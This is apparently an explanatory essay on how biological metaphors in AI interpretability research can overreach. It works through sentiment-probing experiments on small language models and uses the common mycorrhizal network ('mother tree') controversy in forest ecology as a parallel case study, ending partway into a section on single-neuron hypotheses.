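# When biological metaphors outrun the evidence in AI interpretability research

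## What interpretability research studies, and why it borrows from biology

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Much current interpretability work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often borrow terms from biology and neuroscience, such as neurons, circuits, motifs, ablation and anatomy. Some of these terms are harmless names, but others suggest claims that nobody has tested.

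### Why the workings have to be discovered

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody knows, at least in principle, what each line is for. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that engineers instead start a language model with random values for its parameters, the billions of numbers that describe the connections inside it. The model then predicts the next word in passages from a huge collection of text, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. After trillions of rounds the model predicts well, but no engineer has picked any of the final values. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without being able to explain how it works.

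Anyone who has a model's files can read every parameter and record every intermediate number, but neither these numbers nor tests from outside explain how the model produces its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar text.

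### Finding sentiment inside a model

Finding where a language model keeps track of a sentence's sentiment (whether its tone is positive or negative) is a small task that introduces the basic methods. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) attempted this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, using GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small, openly available models. Many of their test sentences came from a template in which a reviewer either found a film incredible and enjoyed it or found it horrible and hated it, and the model had to complete a concluding sentence about the film.

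The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and a further block of arithmetic transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the list at each position. The numbers that an input produces along the way are the network's activations, and they change from layer to layer. In the phrase "You never fail", for example, Tigges and colleagues saw the score for "fail" start out negative and turn positive a few layers later, once the computation had incorporated "never".

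Neurons are the individual units inside those further blocks, and each produces a single number. In the simplest case, one neuron would be highly selective for sentiment, responding strongly to that category and not to others. An earlier team did find a "sentiment neuron" in an older type of network, but the search is usually less successful. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each neuron in a GPT-2 model. The explanations fitted well for somewhat more than 1,000 neurons and failed for the vast majority. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

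Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that researchers take to stand for a concept. A list of several hundred activations is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the feature is present. To get a sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues averaged the activations for positive adjectives and subtracted the average for negative ones. They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probe's direction was nearly the same as the first, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the team scored words from ordinary web pages along the probe's direction, the most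 extreme words had the predicted tone 89% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 with only a cursory human check.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the input. A "sentiment feature" could mean a direction in the activations or the cheerfulness of a film review. Using the word only for the direction is safer, because a review can be cheerful even if the network has no direction for cheerfulness.

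With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that need. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. If h is the list of activations, the SAE looks for an approximation h ≈ Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction and z lists the features' strengths, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form, training minimises

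‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rewriting. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most and names the feature. That name is an interpretation. The list of features is also partly an interpretation because, as Williams and colleagues note, the same model yields a coarser or finer set depending on the experimenter's settings.

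Probes and SAEs show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its main principles. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change part of the network's activity, or remove it (called ablation), and observe the effect. Tigges and colleagues ran a Pythia model on phrases from real film reviews and replaced the activity along a single direction with the activity from a phrase of the opposite tone. Their best direction, found by a method that searches directly for a large effect on the output, reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The team warns that this method can fit one dataset too closely. The probe's direction was good for reading sentiment but reversed the answer in only 16.8%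 of cases. In a larger Pythia model, ablating the sentiment direction at every position in every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews that the model had previously classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

A later paper, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap between what probes can read and what models use. The researchers extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy and anger, from two small Qwen models. Using only these directions, probes could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Yet removing all eight lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions with an equally large effect on the activations. On film reviews the extra loss was even smaller, and it was not statistically significant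 after correction. These results are not directly comparable with the Pythia result, because Khan and colleagues intervened in one layer and Tigges and colleagues in all of them. Even so, a probe's accuracy of about 90% is poor evidence of how much a model depends on what the probe reads.

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one computation in a network. For the template reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. Some heads copy the tone from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie". Others move it from all three words to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its completion. Swapping the circuit's activity at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of the answers, while swapping only the part along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3%. The direction therefore accounts for much but not all of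 the circuit's effect.

### Why researchers reach for biology

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of one of Anthropic's Claude models, gives the main reason for borrowing from biology. Evolution works on simple principles and has produced intricate organisms, and simple training algorithms likewise appear to produce complex mechanisms. Nobody designed either kind of system part by part, and biologists have long experience of studying such systems. A practical reason is that neuroscientists already had ways of recording from, damaging and stimulating a nervous system, which can also be used on artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists ways in which the work is easier on an artificial network, and Keller and Eisenmann describe the probe as essentially a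 method that brain researchers already used on scans.

| In neuroscience | In an artificial network | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from neurons | Reading activations | Researchers can record every unit, on as many inputs as they like, without noise |
| Decoding information from brain scans | Training a probe | A point in a scan averages hundreds of thousands of neurons; a probe has each unit's exact value |
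| Lesioning or silencing | Ablation | Researchers can remove one unit or one direction and then restore it |
| Stimulation | Setting or adding to activations | Researchers can choose any unit, direction and strength |
| Mapping the wiring | Reading the parameters | The strength of each connection comes with the map |

Neuroscientists had also faced the same problems of inference. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can read an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object. The sentiment probe raises the same problem, because information that a probe can read from a model may not affect the model's output.

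*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) recounts Olah asking a neuroscience conference for help with language models. It agrees that some of the same tools suit both artificial and biological networks, but holds that artificial networks still differ from the brain in some fundamental ways. Researchers can therefore use methods from one field in the other, but they have to establish findings separately in each kind of network.

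### Label, hypothesis, evidence

A metaphor uses a word from one domain to name something in another, which suggests an analogy without stating it. An analogy states that two systems are alike in some way, and people infer further likenesses from it. Interpretability researchers use biological terms in three ways in their papers, and these uses deserve different treatment.

Often a biological term is only a label. Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization motif", with "motif" taken from systems biology, for the gathering of sentiment at commas and at words like "movie". Replacing "motif" with "recurring pattern" would not change any number in the paper.

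A term can also suggest hypotheses. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), also by Olah, is a list of these, offered as speculation to be taken "with a big grain of salt". For example, dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and perhaps separately trained networks learn the same features. Researchers can test this by training several networks and comparing them. If the features do not match, the hypothesis fails and the analogy has done no harm. Lindsey and colleagues similarly hypothesise that features are the basic units of a model, as cells are of an organism, but they caution against taking the comparison too literally because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

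The analogy becomes a problem when people use it as evidence. For example, somebody might argue that a language model must have an emotion centre because brains have regions that deal with emotion. However well supported, that fact about brains doesn't show what is in the model. Real cases are usually less obvious. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the word "neuron" itself misled researchers into assuming that a single position in a network's list of activations must mean something, by analogy with biological neurons, which are real objects that scientists can measure and manipulate.

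This history may be overstated, because there is also a reasonable argument for studying single neurons that doesn't depend on the brain analogy. Barez and colleagues explain that the blocks containing the neurons apply a non-linear operation to each one separately, which makes individual neurons mathematically distinct. No operation singles out individual positions in the running list that passes between layers, so the argument doesn't apply there. The word "neuron" therefore doesn't tell readers in which parts of a model it is reasonable to assume that single units are worth studying, and in which parts that assumption is unfounded.

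Olah writes that he once thought the link with neuroscience was superficial, but changed his mind because he kept finding things in artificial networks that neuroscientists had found before. That track record is some evidence, and a fair reason to test the next borrowed idea early. But it is a weak reason to believe the idea without testing it, partly because matches are easier to remember than failures to match, and partly because it is so easy to look inside an artificial network and check.

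### The question for a reader

Overreach is a claim stronger or more general than its evidence supports. It can develop in small steps, as in these four claims: (1) a probe can read sentiment from GPT-2's activations; (2) changing one direction in a Pythia model reverses many of its verdicts; (3) language models represent sentiment along a single direction; and (4) language models feel the mood of what they read. The experiments support the first two. The third generalizes from a few small models, and Tigges and colleagues themselves wonder whether they found one universal direction or only the main component of several. The experiments provide no evidence about the fourth, and Khan and colleagues, whose title asks about feeling, state that their emotion vectors do not refer to subjective experience.

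Careful authors usually state such limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. Someone who reads only a retelling of the best cases may never learn this. How can a reader tell when a vivid description goes beyond the experimental evidence?

In 2023, three forest ecologists reassessed popular claims about the fungal networks said to link trees. They found that the claims went well beyond the field evidence and that scientific papers had contributed to the problem. Their reassessment suggests a series of steps for interpretability researchers, who face a similar question. The first is to restate the metaphor as claims that a test could contradict. The second is to compare the finding with a null case, such as a randomised network, which has the same design but random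 weights and so has learned nothing. Researchers would then rule out other explanations of the result and check how later papers and the press have reported it. The last step is to choose rules for reviewing and replication that would catch similar overreach in future.

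## The forest network claims and what the reassessment found

Mycorrhizal fungi colonise the roots of most land plants. Their fine threads, or hyphae, bring the plant water and nutrients from the soil, and the plant supplies the fungus with carbon as sugar. A common mycorrhizal network (CMN) is a continuous link that a single genetic individual of fungus forms between the roots of two or more plants. Both sides in the forest dispute accept that such links exist, but they disagree about how common the links are, how much carbon travels through them from tree to tree, and whether seedlings benefit.

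### From a seedling experiment to the "mother tree"

The popular account goes back to a field experiment that *Nature* published in August 1997. In *Net Transfer of Carbon between Ectomycorrhizal Tree Species in the Field*, Simard, Perry and colleagues traced carbon between seedlings of paper birch and Douglas-fir. Both species form ectomycorrhizas, in which the fungus sheathes the root tips, and they can share the same fungi. Western redcedar grew alongside them as a control because it partners with a different group, the arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, and so should be unable to join the network.

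The team tracked the carbon with isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in mass but take part in the same reactions. They gave one species carbon dioxide containing carbon-13 and the other carbon dioxide containing carbon-14, then looked for each isotope in the other species. Labelling both species let them subtract one flow from the other. Douglas-fir had an average net gain equal to 6% of its isotope uptake through photosynthesis, and shading the Douglas-fir changed the amount. The redcedars absorbed only a little of the isotopes, which the team took as a sign that most of the carbon had travelled between birch and Douglas-fir directly through hyphae.

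In the same year, much of the same team reported a less clear result from the laboratory. In *Reciprocal transfer of carbon isotopes between ectomycorrhizal Betula papyrifera and Pseudotsuga menziesii*, Simard, Jones and colleagues (1997) grew one birch and one Douglas-fir in each of twelve acrylic boxes. Each seedling had its own pouch of soil, with 28-micrometre pores that stopped roots but let hyphae through. In half of the boxes, the researchers cut the hyphae between the pouches with a razor blade ten minutes before labelling. They then gave the shoots labelled gas for an hour and harvested the plants six days later. About 5% of the isotope had moved between the species, but cutting the hyphae made no significant difference. The researchers wrote that this left the relative importance of hyphae and soil in question. The result shows that carbon can reach a neighbour without hyphae, but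 it doesn't show that hyphae carried nothing, because an experiment with six boxes per treatment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The field result got more publicity. *Nature*'s editors put it on the cover with the phrase "wood-wide web". Two days later, in the *Science News* article *Communism in trees goes underground*, Strauss (1997) wrote that some trees seem to "give according to their abilities and receive according to their needs". Simard's 2021 memoir, *Finding the Mother Tree*, brought a second metaphor to the public. The website of the Mother Tree Project, a large forest experiment that Simard leads, describes mother trees as hubs that use the fungal network to supply seedlings with the resources they need to grow. This description makes "mother tree" a causal claim rather than just a label for a big tree with many fungal links.

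Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema compared such claims with the field evidence in *Positive citation bias and overinterpreted results lead to misinformation on common mycorrhizal networks in forests* (2023). Jones had co-written both 1997 papers, and Karst had published a network study with Simard. David Perry, who also co-wrote both 1997 papers, later joined Simard in replying to the critics.

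The three ecologists examined claims that CMNs are widespread in forests, that they carry resources which help seedlings, and that mature trees use them to favour their own offspring. They also found that unsupported citations had become more common in scientific papers. Karst's university, the University of Alberta, summarised their position in *Do trees really ‘talk’ to each other through underground fungal networks?* (2023), saying that science has proved that CMNs exist, but there is no strong evidence that they benefit trees and their seedlings.

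### How common the networks are

To map a network, researchers collect root tips, identify each tree and each fungus by its DNA, and look for the same fungal individual on different trees. Karst, Jones and Hoeksema found only five such studies, in two forest types. The Mother Tree Project says plainly that CMNs exist, and it also lists five mapping studies, four from the interior Douglas-fir forests of British Columbia and one from pine forest in Japan. The two sides therefore largely agree on how many maps exist.

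The best-known map, by Beiler and colleagues (2010), covers a plot of 30 by 30 metres and draws a line between any two trees that share the same individual fungus. The line doesn't prove that an unbroken thread connects the trees, because a fungus can break into separate pieces with the same DNA. Robinson, Ammer and colleagues (2023), in *Mother trees, altruistic fungi, and the perils of plant personification*, agree that the pattern implies physical links, but point out that Beiler's team did not show that the links were intact or that carbon moved through them.

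Five mapping studies in two forest types cannot establish that common mycorrhizal networks are widespread, but the small number of maps is not evidence that the networks are rare. The Mother Tree Project offers a plausible reason why so few maps exist: most of the countries richest in tree species cannot afford such intensive work, and leading journals rarely publish extensions of earlier discoveries.

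Some plants that live on fungi provide evidence for CMNs that doesn't depend on maps. About 580 plant species have no chlorophyll and get all their carbon from fungi. Hundreds of them rely on mycorrhizal fungi, which can digest little or no dead matter and so must get carbon from green plants nearby. Merckx, Gomes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mycoheterotrophy in the wood-wide web* that the plants without chlorophyll that rely on these fungi could not survive without a CMN. Some take several years to go from germination to fruiting, so their links must last or keep re-forming. They grow in forests around the world, on fungi from most of the major mycorrhizal groups.

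This is good evidence that lasting CMNs can form in many kinds of forest. It is less informative about how many trees in an ordinary forest are linked to one another, because plants of this kind are often locally rare and each link joins a tree to a small herb rather than to another tree.

### What moves from tree to tree, and by which route

Karst, Jones and Hoeksema reviewed 26 field studies of the claim that CMNs carry resources that help seedlings. The claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. Henriksson, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining the evidence for the mother tree hypothesis*, set out what an experiment would have to show. Carbon from the donor must enter the receiving plant's own tissue, it must get there through the CMN, and the connection must increase the amount beyond what other processes deliver. The mother tree hypothesis also requires a net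 flow from large trees to seedlings. That flow must be large enough to matter to the seedling, and detecting it is not sufficient evidence of this, because instruments can detect amounts of isotope far too small to feed a plant.

The route is the hardest part to establish, because carbon has many ways of reaching a neighbour without a network:

- Roots and fungi release carbon dioxide, which the neighbour's leaves or roots can take up.
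- Roots and hyphae leak sugars and acids, which diffuse through the soil or move with its water.
- Dead roots and hyphae decay, and microbes and soil animals spread their carbon.

Researchers can use a potted plant with no connection to the soil to measure how much carbon arrives through the air. They have mostly used mesh to study the routes through the soil. Teste and colleagues (2009) placed a mesh bag, 15 centimetres wide and 35 deep, between labelled Douglas-fir saplings and seedlings half a metre away, and varied the pore size.

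| Barrier | Roots | Thick fungal strands | Single hyphae | Soil water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Passes |
| 250-micrometre mesh | Blocked | Pass | Pass | Passes |
| 35-micrometre mesh | Blocked | Blocked | Pass | Passes |
| 0.5-micrometre mesh | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passes, perhaps more slowly |

If hyphae carry much of the carbon, seedlings behind the finest mesh should receive less than those behind coarser mesh. Henriksson and colleagues tested this using data from the published graphs. Some seedlings had extra carbon-13 in their shoots, so carbon had reached the plants themselves. But the amount did not differ significantly between the three mesh sizes (P > 0.78, where P is the probability of differences at least this large if mesh size had no effect). Seedlings with no mesh received more than the rest (P < 0.03), but they also had contact with the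 donor's roots.

Henriksson and colleagues conclude that Teste's team should have rejected the hypothesis of transfer through hyphae. That conclusion is too strong, because a noisy experiment can fail to detect a real difference. It is safer to conclude that these data give no reason to prefer the network route to the soil route. Teste's team were cautious about carbon and wrote that the role of resource transfer remained uncertain. A 2008 University of British Columbia thesis, *Role of mycorrhizal networks in dry Douglas-fir forests*, had been more positive, concluding that networks can facilitate carbon transfer and be important in regeneration.

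Teste and colleagues were also more confident about nitrogen. They found labelled nitrogen in three of eight seedlings without a barrier and in none behind the finest mesh, and concluded that seedlings receive nitrogen through CMNs. In the reanalysis, the two groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.65 for shoots and 0.47 for roots). Even a clear difference would not have shown that the nitrogen came through the network, because removing the barrier lets in roots as well as hyphae.

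Mesh may also slow the movement of water through soil. Holes make up 40–50% of the area of a coarse mesh but only about 1% of a mesh with one-micrometre pores, and installing either can leave gaps in the soil. A fine mesh might therefore reduce carbon transfer even if hyphae carried none, and the researcher would wrongly attribute to the network carbon that had moved in soil water.

The other experiments that Henriksson and colleagues examine have similar problems. In Arctic tundra, Deslippe and Simard (2011) estimated that dwarf birches passed on 1.4% of the label through soil, 4.1% through mycorrhizal connections and 5.2% through underground stems and root grafts. The hypothesis predicts more transfer through mycorrhizal connections than through soil, but individual plants varied so much that the mycorrhizal figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. Klein and colleagues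 (2016) reported a much larger flow, with 40-metre trees getting 40% of the carbon in their fine roots from neighbours, but they had no comparison group without fungal links.

Klein's estimate also came from whole fine roots, which contain a lot of fungus. Carbon in the fungus on a neighbour's root may never enter the neighbour. Audisio and colleagues (2024) separated the two tissues in an experiment described in the University of Göttingen's *Are trees exchanging carbon via a wood wide web?* They gave a young beech carbon-13, waited five days and dissected the root tips of a nearby tree. Within the roots, they found the carbon-13 only in tissue that the fungus had colonised. The pattern was the same, with smaller amounts, when the neighbour was a Douglas-fir. Five days may be too short to catch slow transfer, and other teams have found labelled carbon in stems and shoots. Still, the result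 shows how measuring whole roots can overstate the carbon a tree receives.

The critics accept that carbon can travel inside a fungus from one plant's roots to another's. Laboratory researchers have shown this by autoradiography, which makes an image of where radioactive material has gone. Finlay and Read (1986) used it to follow carbon-14 from a donor plant into the fungal sheath on another plant's roots, and in some cases into that plant's shoots. Wu and colleagues (2001) saw the carbon reach the sheath but not the shoots. The critics also accept that plants without chlorophyll get their carbon from other plants through fungi. Henriksson and colleagues say it is an interesting but unproven hypothesis that tree seedlings also get carbon this way.

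There is now a first hint that some young trees might get carbon through fungi. The University of Bayreuth's *First Indication of Carbon Uptake via Fungi in Young Woody Plants* (2025) reports that Zahn and colleagues measured isotopes in 41 plant species from the shaded understorey of forests in Panama. Carbon that has passed through a fungus tends to contain more of the heavy isotope, and the young plants of certain tree species had this signature. The researchers infer that the carbon probably came from mature trees. They did not trace it from any particular tree, and Zahn calls for more field and laboratory work to substantiate the finding.

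### Whether seedlings benefit

Researchers also use mesh to test growth and survival. They plant seedlings near larger trees, some behind fine mesh, some behind coarser mesh and some with no barrier. The difference between fine and coarse mesh is supposed to measure the effect of joining the network, and the difference between coarse mesh and no mesh the effect of the neighbours' roots, which usually compete with the seedling. Karst, Jones and Hoeksema found that only 5 of 28 experiments had a significant positive network effect that a negative root effect did not completely offset. (Robinson and colleagues, who cite this result in support of their own criticism, misreport it as five of 18.)

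Even a positive result has several possible explanations. Fine mesh cuts a seedling off from any link to the big tree, but it also keeps the seedling's fungi from foraging in the soil outside the bag, which may be why the seedling grows poorly. The seedling may also acquire a different set of fungi, since hyphae from established trees cannot reach it. The mesh may keep out harmful fungi too, which would help the seedling and hide a real benefit of the network. These confounds bias the result in different directions, so researchers can't simply subtract a standard correction.

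In trenching, an older method, foresters dig a trench around a plot and cut everything that crosses it, including the big trees' roots and any hyphae linking them to the seedlings. If help through the network outweighed competition, trenching should slow the seedlings' growth. Henriksson and colleagues replot data from two studies, one of beech under beech and one of Douglas-fir under Norway spruce, in which young trees in trenched plots grew faster than those in untrenched plots with the same amount of light. In Swedish pine forests, trees within five metres of large trees left from the previous stand grew 24% less than trees farther away.

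These are net effects, so a seedling could gain something through fungi but lose more to its neighbour's roots. Trenching cannot separate the two because it removes both. The findings count against the popular picture, in which the big tree's support leaves seedlings better off overall, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit. Field patterns don't all agree, either. Simard and colleagues (2021) found the most seedlings near retained trees in a Douglas-fir forest in British Columbia, though more seed also falls there.

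The Mother Tree Project interprets the evidence differently. It says three studies by Simard's group found that seedlings did better, especially in survival, with full access to a CMN. The advantage was greatest for seedlings grown from seed, for those 2.5 to 5 metres from mature trees, and in dry places. This claim is more specific and more plausible than the popular one. But seedlings with full access to a CMN also have access to more soil and to the established trees' fungi, so better survival doesn't show that the mature trees sent them anything.

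A more recent experiment is evidence that a tree can receive carbon from a neighbour without growing faster. In *Mycorrhizal networks*, an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, Frew, Varga and Klein (2025) report that Livne-Luzon and colleagues (2025) found carbon moving from sunlit pines to shaded oak saplings, which grew no better for it. The oaks did store more carbohydrate in their roots than unconnected ones, which might help them later, for instance in a drought.

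### Whether mature trees favour their offspring

Karst, Jones and Hoeksema found no published field study supporting the claim that mature trees send resources or warning signals preferentially to their offspring through CMNs. The closest published evidence is a laboratory study by Pickles and colleagues (2017), who paired Douglas-fir seedlings with relatives and with unrelated seedlings. More labelled carbon reached relatives, but only in two of the four families. The carbon reached them whether or not the mesh between seedlings let fungal hyphae through, and Pickles's team suggested that roots or fungi had released it and the neighbour's fungi had absorbed it. The amounts were too small to feed the receiving plant. The study is some evidence that relatedness affects carbon movement in certain families, but not that carbon travels to kin through a network.

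The Mother Tree Project again answers the question "Do trees recognize kin?" with a plain yes, and lists two journal papers, a review and three graduate theses from Simard's group. Robinson and colleagues point out that one master's thesis from the group contradicts the claim that trees use networks to send resources preferentially to their kin. They also trace the claim about warning signals to a single peer-reviewed study. In that greenhouse experiment, the signalling stopped once the plants' roots could interact, as roots in a forest always do.

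In *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*, Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025) concede to their critics that the underground mechanism of kin recognition "remains elusive". They call the critics' dismissal short-sighted because the discovery could lead to more varied ways of regenerating forests. It might, but a finding's possible usefulness is not evidence for it. The published evidence is also much stronger for plants recognising their kin than for plants feeding them.

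### The reply to the critics

Simard, Ryan and Perry answer all three critical papers of 2023 together. They dispute how Karst's team selected and counted citations, but most of the reply concerns the forest evidence. (The journal names a single reviewer, Miranda Hart, and discloses that she shared an affiliation with two of the authors.)

They argue first that carbon moves through networks, roots and soil at the same time, so evidence for one pathway doesn't rule out another. They are right, and anyone who treats movement through soil as proof that hyphae carry nothing is mistaken. They add that they discussed the alternatives in their papers all along, and Robinson and colleagues agree that papers of this kind included caveats that others then ignored. But if several pathways operate together, finding labelled carbon in a seedling doesn't show how much came through the network, so a claim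 about what the network does for seedlings needs an estimate of its share.

For that share, their best evidence is the redcedar in the 1997 field experiment. It received 18% as much labelled carbon as passed between birch and Douglas-fir. If soil had delivered equal amounts to redcedar and Douglas-fir, the other 82% must have come through the network. Suppose instead that Douglas-fir and its fungi absorb k times as much leaked carbon from the soil as redcedar does. Then

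network's share = 1 − 0.18k

The share is 64% if k is 2, 46% if k is 3, and zero if k is about 5.6. Simard, Ryan and Perry consider a difference that large highly unlikely, because the redcedars' roots and shoots were as healthy as those of the other species.

That is a reasonable argument against the extreme view that the network carried nothing, but it is much weaker support for the 82%, because k could easily be 2 or 3. Robinson and Fitter (1999), in *The magnitude and control of carbon transfer between plants*, had already suggested that ectomycorrhizal plants might have denser hyphae and so collect more leaked carbon. The type of fungus may also matter. Frew and colleagues describe ectomycorrhizal fungi as users of organic nutrient sources and arbuscular fungi as scavengers of inorganic ones, so a redcedar could be well supplied with minerals and still absorb few leaked sugars. Simard,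 Ryan and Perry criticise Robinson and colleagues for mixing up the two types, which they say have distinct ecological functions. That difference is also a reason to be cautious about using one type as the control for the other.

A later pot experiment further weakens the redcedar argument. Avital and colleagues (2022) found that carbon moved from oaks to cypresses, whose fungi are normally incompatible, in amounts similar to those between compatible species. The experiment does not conclusively refute the argument, because some trees can host both types of fungus and the method produced one impossible estimate, that a seedling had received 118% of its carbon from its neighbour.

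The reply makes a stronger case about shoots. Simard, Ryan and Perry object to the suggestion that transferred carbon stays in the roots, and cite several studies, their own and others', that found it in shoots. Henriksson and colleagues also report that carbon reached the shoots in the Teste data. Simard, Ryan and Perry also argue that carbon could help a seedling without reaching its shoots, by supporting the roots and fungi that gather other nutrients. In one study of Douglas-fir in low light, magnesium, not carbon, limited growth. The idea is testable, but confirming it would require an experiment showing that the extra carbon led to more nutrient uptake and better growth.

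They also say that the critics demand controls which nobody could achieve in a forest. Merckx and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the importance of CMNs, point out that excluding movement through soil would require an air gap that only hyphae could cross. Mycorrhizal fungi grow through soil, so this set-up would hardly resemble a forest, and carbon might still cross the gap in the film of water that coats the hyphae. The difficulty is real, but it limits what researchers can conclude as well as what critics can demand. If no feasible control can separate two routes, researchers can conclude only that carbon moved by an unknown mixture of both. Henriksson and colleagues ask only for either a control that excludes the alternatives or an explicit statement that the test is inconclusive.

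Karst, Jones and Hoeksema left out studies of "nurse trees", older plants near which seedlings establish better, because such studies can't separate the effect of a common mycorrhizal network (CMN) from the benefit of acquiring suitable fungi. Simard, Ryan and Perry reply that helping seedlings establish may be the most important thing CMNs do, so leaving these studies out biases the review. The objection has some merit, since anyone deciding whether to keep old trees standing should look at these studies.

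On Mount Fuji, Nara (2006) found that willow seedlings in bare volcanic soil grew better beside an older willow with ectomycorrhizal fungi than beside one without. The older willow may have supplied carbon or nutrients through a lasting fungal link, or it may only have passed on fungi that the soil lacked. Either would be a good reason to keep old trees, but only the first would be evidence of feeding through a network.

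The reply also argues that critics have a duty to offer explanations more probable than the published ones, and that Karst's team did not. Critics have no such duty, because they can show that an experiment would give the same result under two explanations without knowing which is true. Simard's own laboratory paper did this in 1997 when it left open which route the carbon took. Critics would need evidence to claim that hyphae carry no carbon, but Karst, Jones and Hoeksema do not claim this. Henriksson and colleagues do offer alternatives, including that fungi absorb leaked carbon and use it for their own needs. They argue that these alternatives fit evolutionary theory better because a fungus gains nothing obvious by feeding a seedling. That argument is based on plausibility rather than measurement, and the plants without chlorophyll show that fungi can lose carbon to plants anyway.

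Finally, Simard, Ryan and Perry object to comparisons between dry Douglas-fir forests in Canada and boreal pine forests in Europe, and deny that their papers ever generalised to all forests. Much of Henriksson's evidence on seedling growth does come from boreal pines, which need open ground, whereas interior Douglas-fir regenerates in shade. The trenching results for Douglas-fir are harder to dismiss. If the findings apply to particular forests, public descriptions should specify which ones, but the Mother Tree Project defines a mother tree as a large tree "within a forest", without saying which kind.

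### What counts as a network

Some of the disagreement is about how to define a common mycorrhizal network (CMN). Karst, Jones and Hoeksema require continuous hyphae between plants. Selosse and colleagues (2006), in *Mycorrhizal networks*, used a looser definition, an underground network of mycorrhizal fungi linking plant roots. The same root samples could support the existence of a CMN under the looser definition but not the stricter one, because finding shared fungi is much easier than showing that the hyphae are continuous.

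Rillig and colleagues have proposed separate terms for the different kinds of network. As Frew and colleagues explain, a "common mycorrhizal network with hyphal continuity" is the strict physical link, while a "common fungal network" also includes looser associations without continuous hyphae. Frew and colleagues, who include Tamir Klein, the leader of the study of 40-metre trees, welcome the wider framework because fungi can affect neighbouring plants in many ways besides carrying resources between them. The proposal is useful as long as writers keep the two terms apart and don't treat evidence of a network in the wide sense as evidence of the carbon transfer that only the narrow sense suggests.

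For *Mycorrhizal fungal symbionts shape plant growth responses to experimental warming and drought* (2026), Anthony, Zarsav and colleagues grew beech and Scots pine seedlings for two years at four forest sites in Switzerland and harvested 572 of them. Nylon mesh stopped the fungi around some seedlings from forming the thick strands that carry water and nutrients over long distances. Where the strands could form, the effects of drought were 10–25% smaller. This is direct field evidence that extensive fungal growth helps young trees. But the researchers tested access to fungal strands and did not trace anything from one tree to another, so the seedlings may have benefited because their fungi could reach more soil.

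Someone could still retell this result as proof that trees support each other through drought. That would repeat the pattern of the earlier claims, in which researchers observed a real phenomenon, made a stronger claim about what it does, and used a control that could not separate the two. The same pattern can occur in research on neural networks.

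## Hypotheses that interpretability took from neuroscience and biology

Interpretability researchers have borrowed hypotheses as well as words from biology. They have spent years testing four of these hypotheses: that a single unit in a network represents a single thing, that a network's activity is a sum of a few features, that separately trained networks develop the same parts, and that a network trained to track its position develops units that respond like cells in a rat's brain.

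### Single cells and single units

Since the 1950s, physiologists have studied the brain by recording from one neuron at a time and noting what makes it fire. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the best-known example, a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Neurons of this kind also fired at the pictured person's written or spoken name, so they weren't just detecting a hairstyle or a pose.

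Science writers connected these neurons with the "grandmother cell", a neuron that stands for one person or thing. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told MIT students in 1969, about a surgeon who removes the brain cells for a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Barwich argues that nobody ever defined the term precisely. It remained unclear, for example, whether the cell should respond to one grandmother or to any, and to her voice as well as her face.

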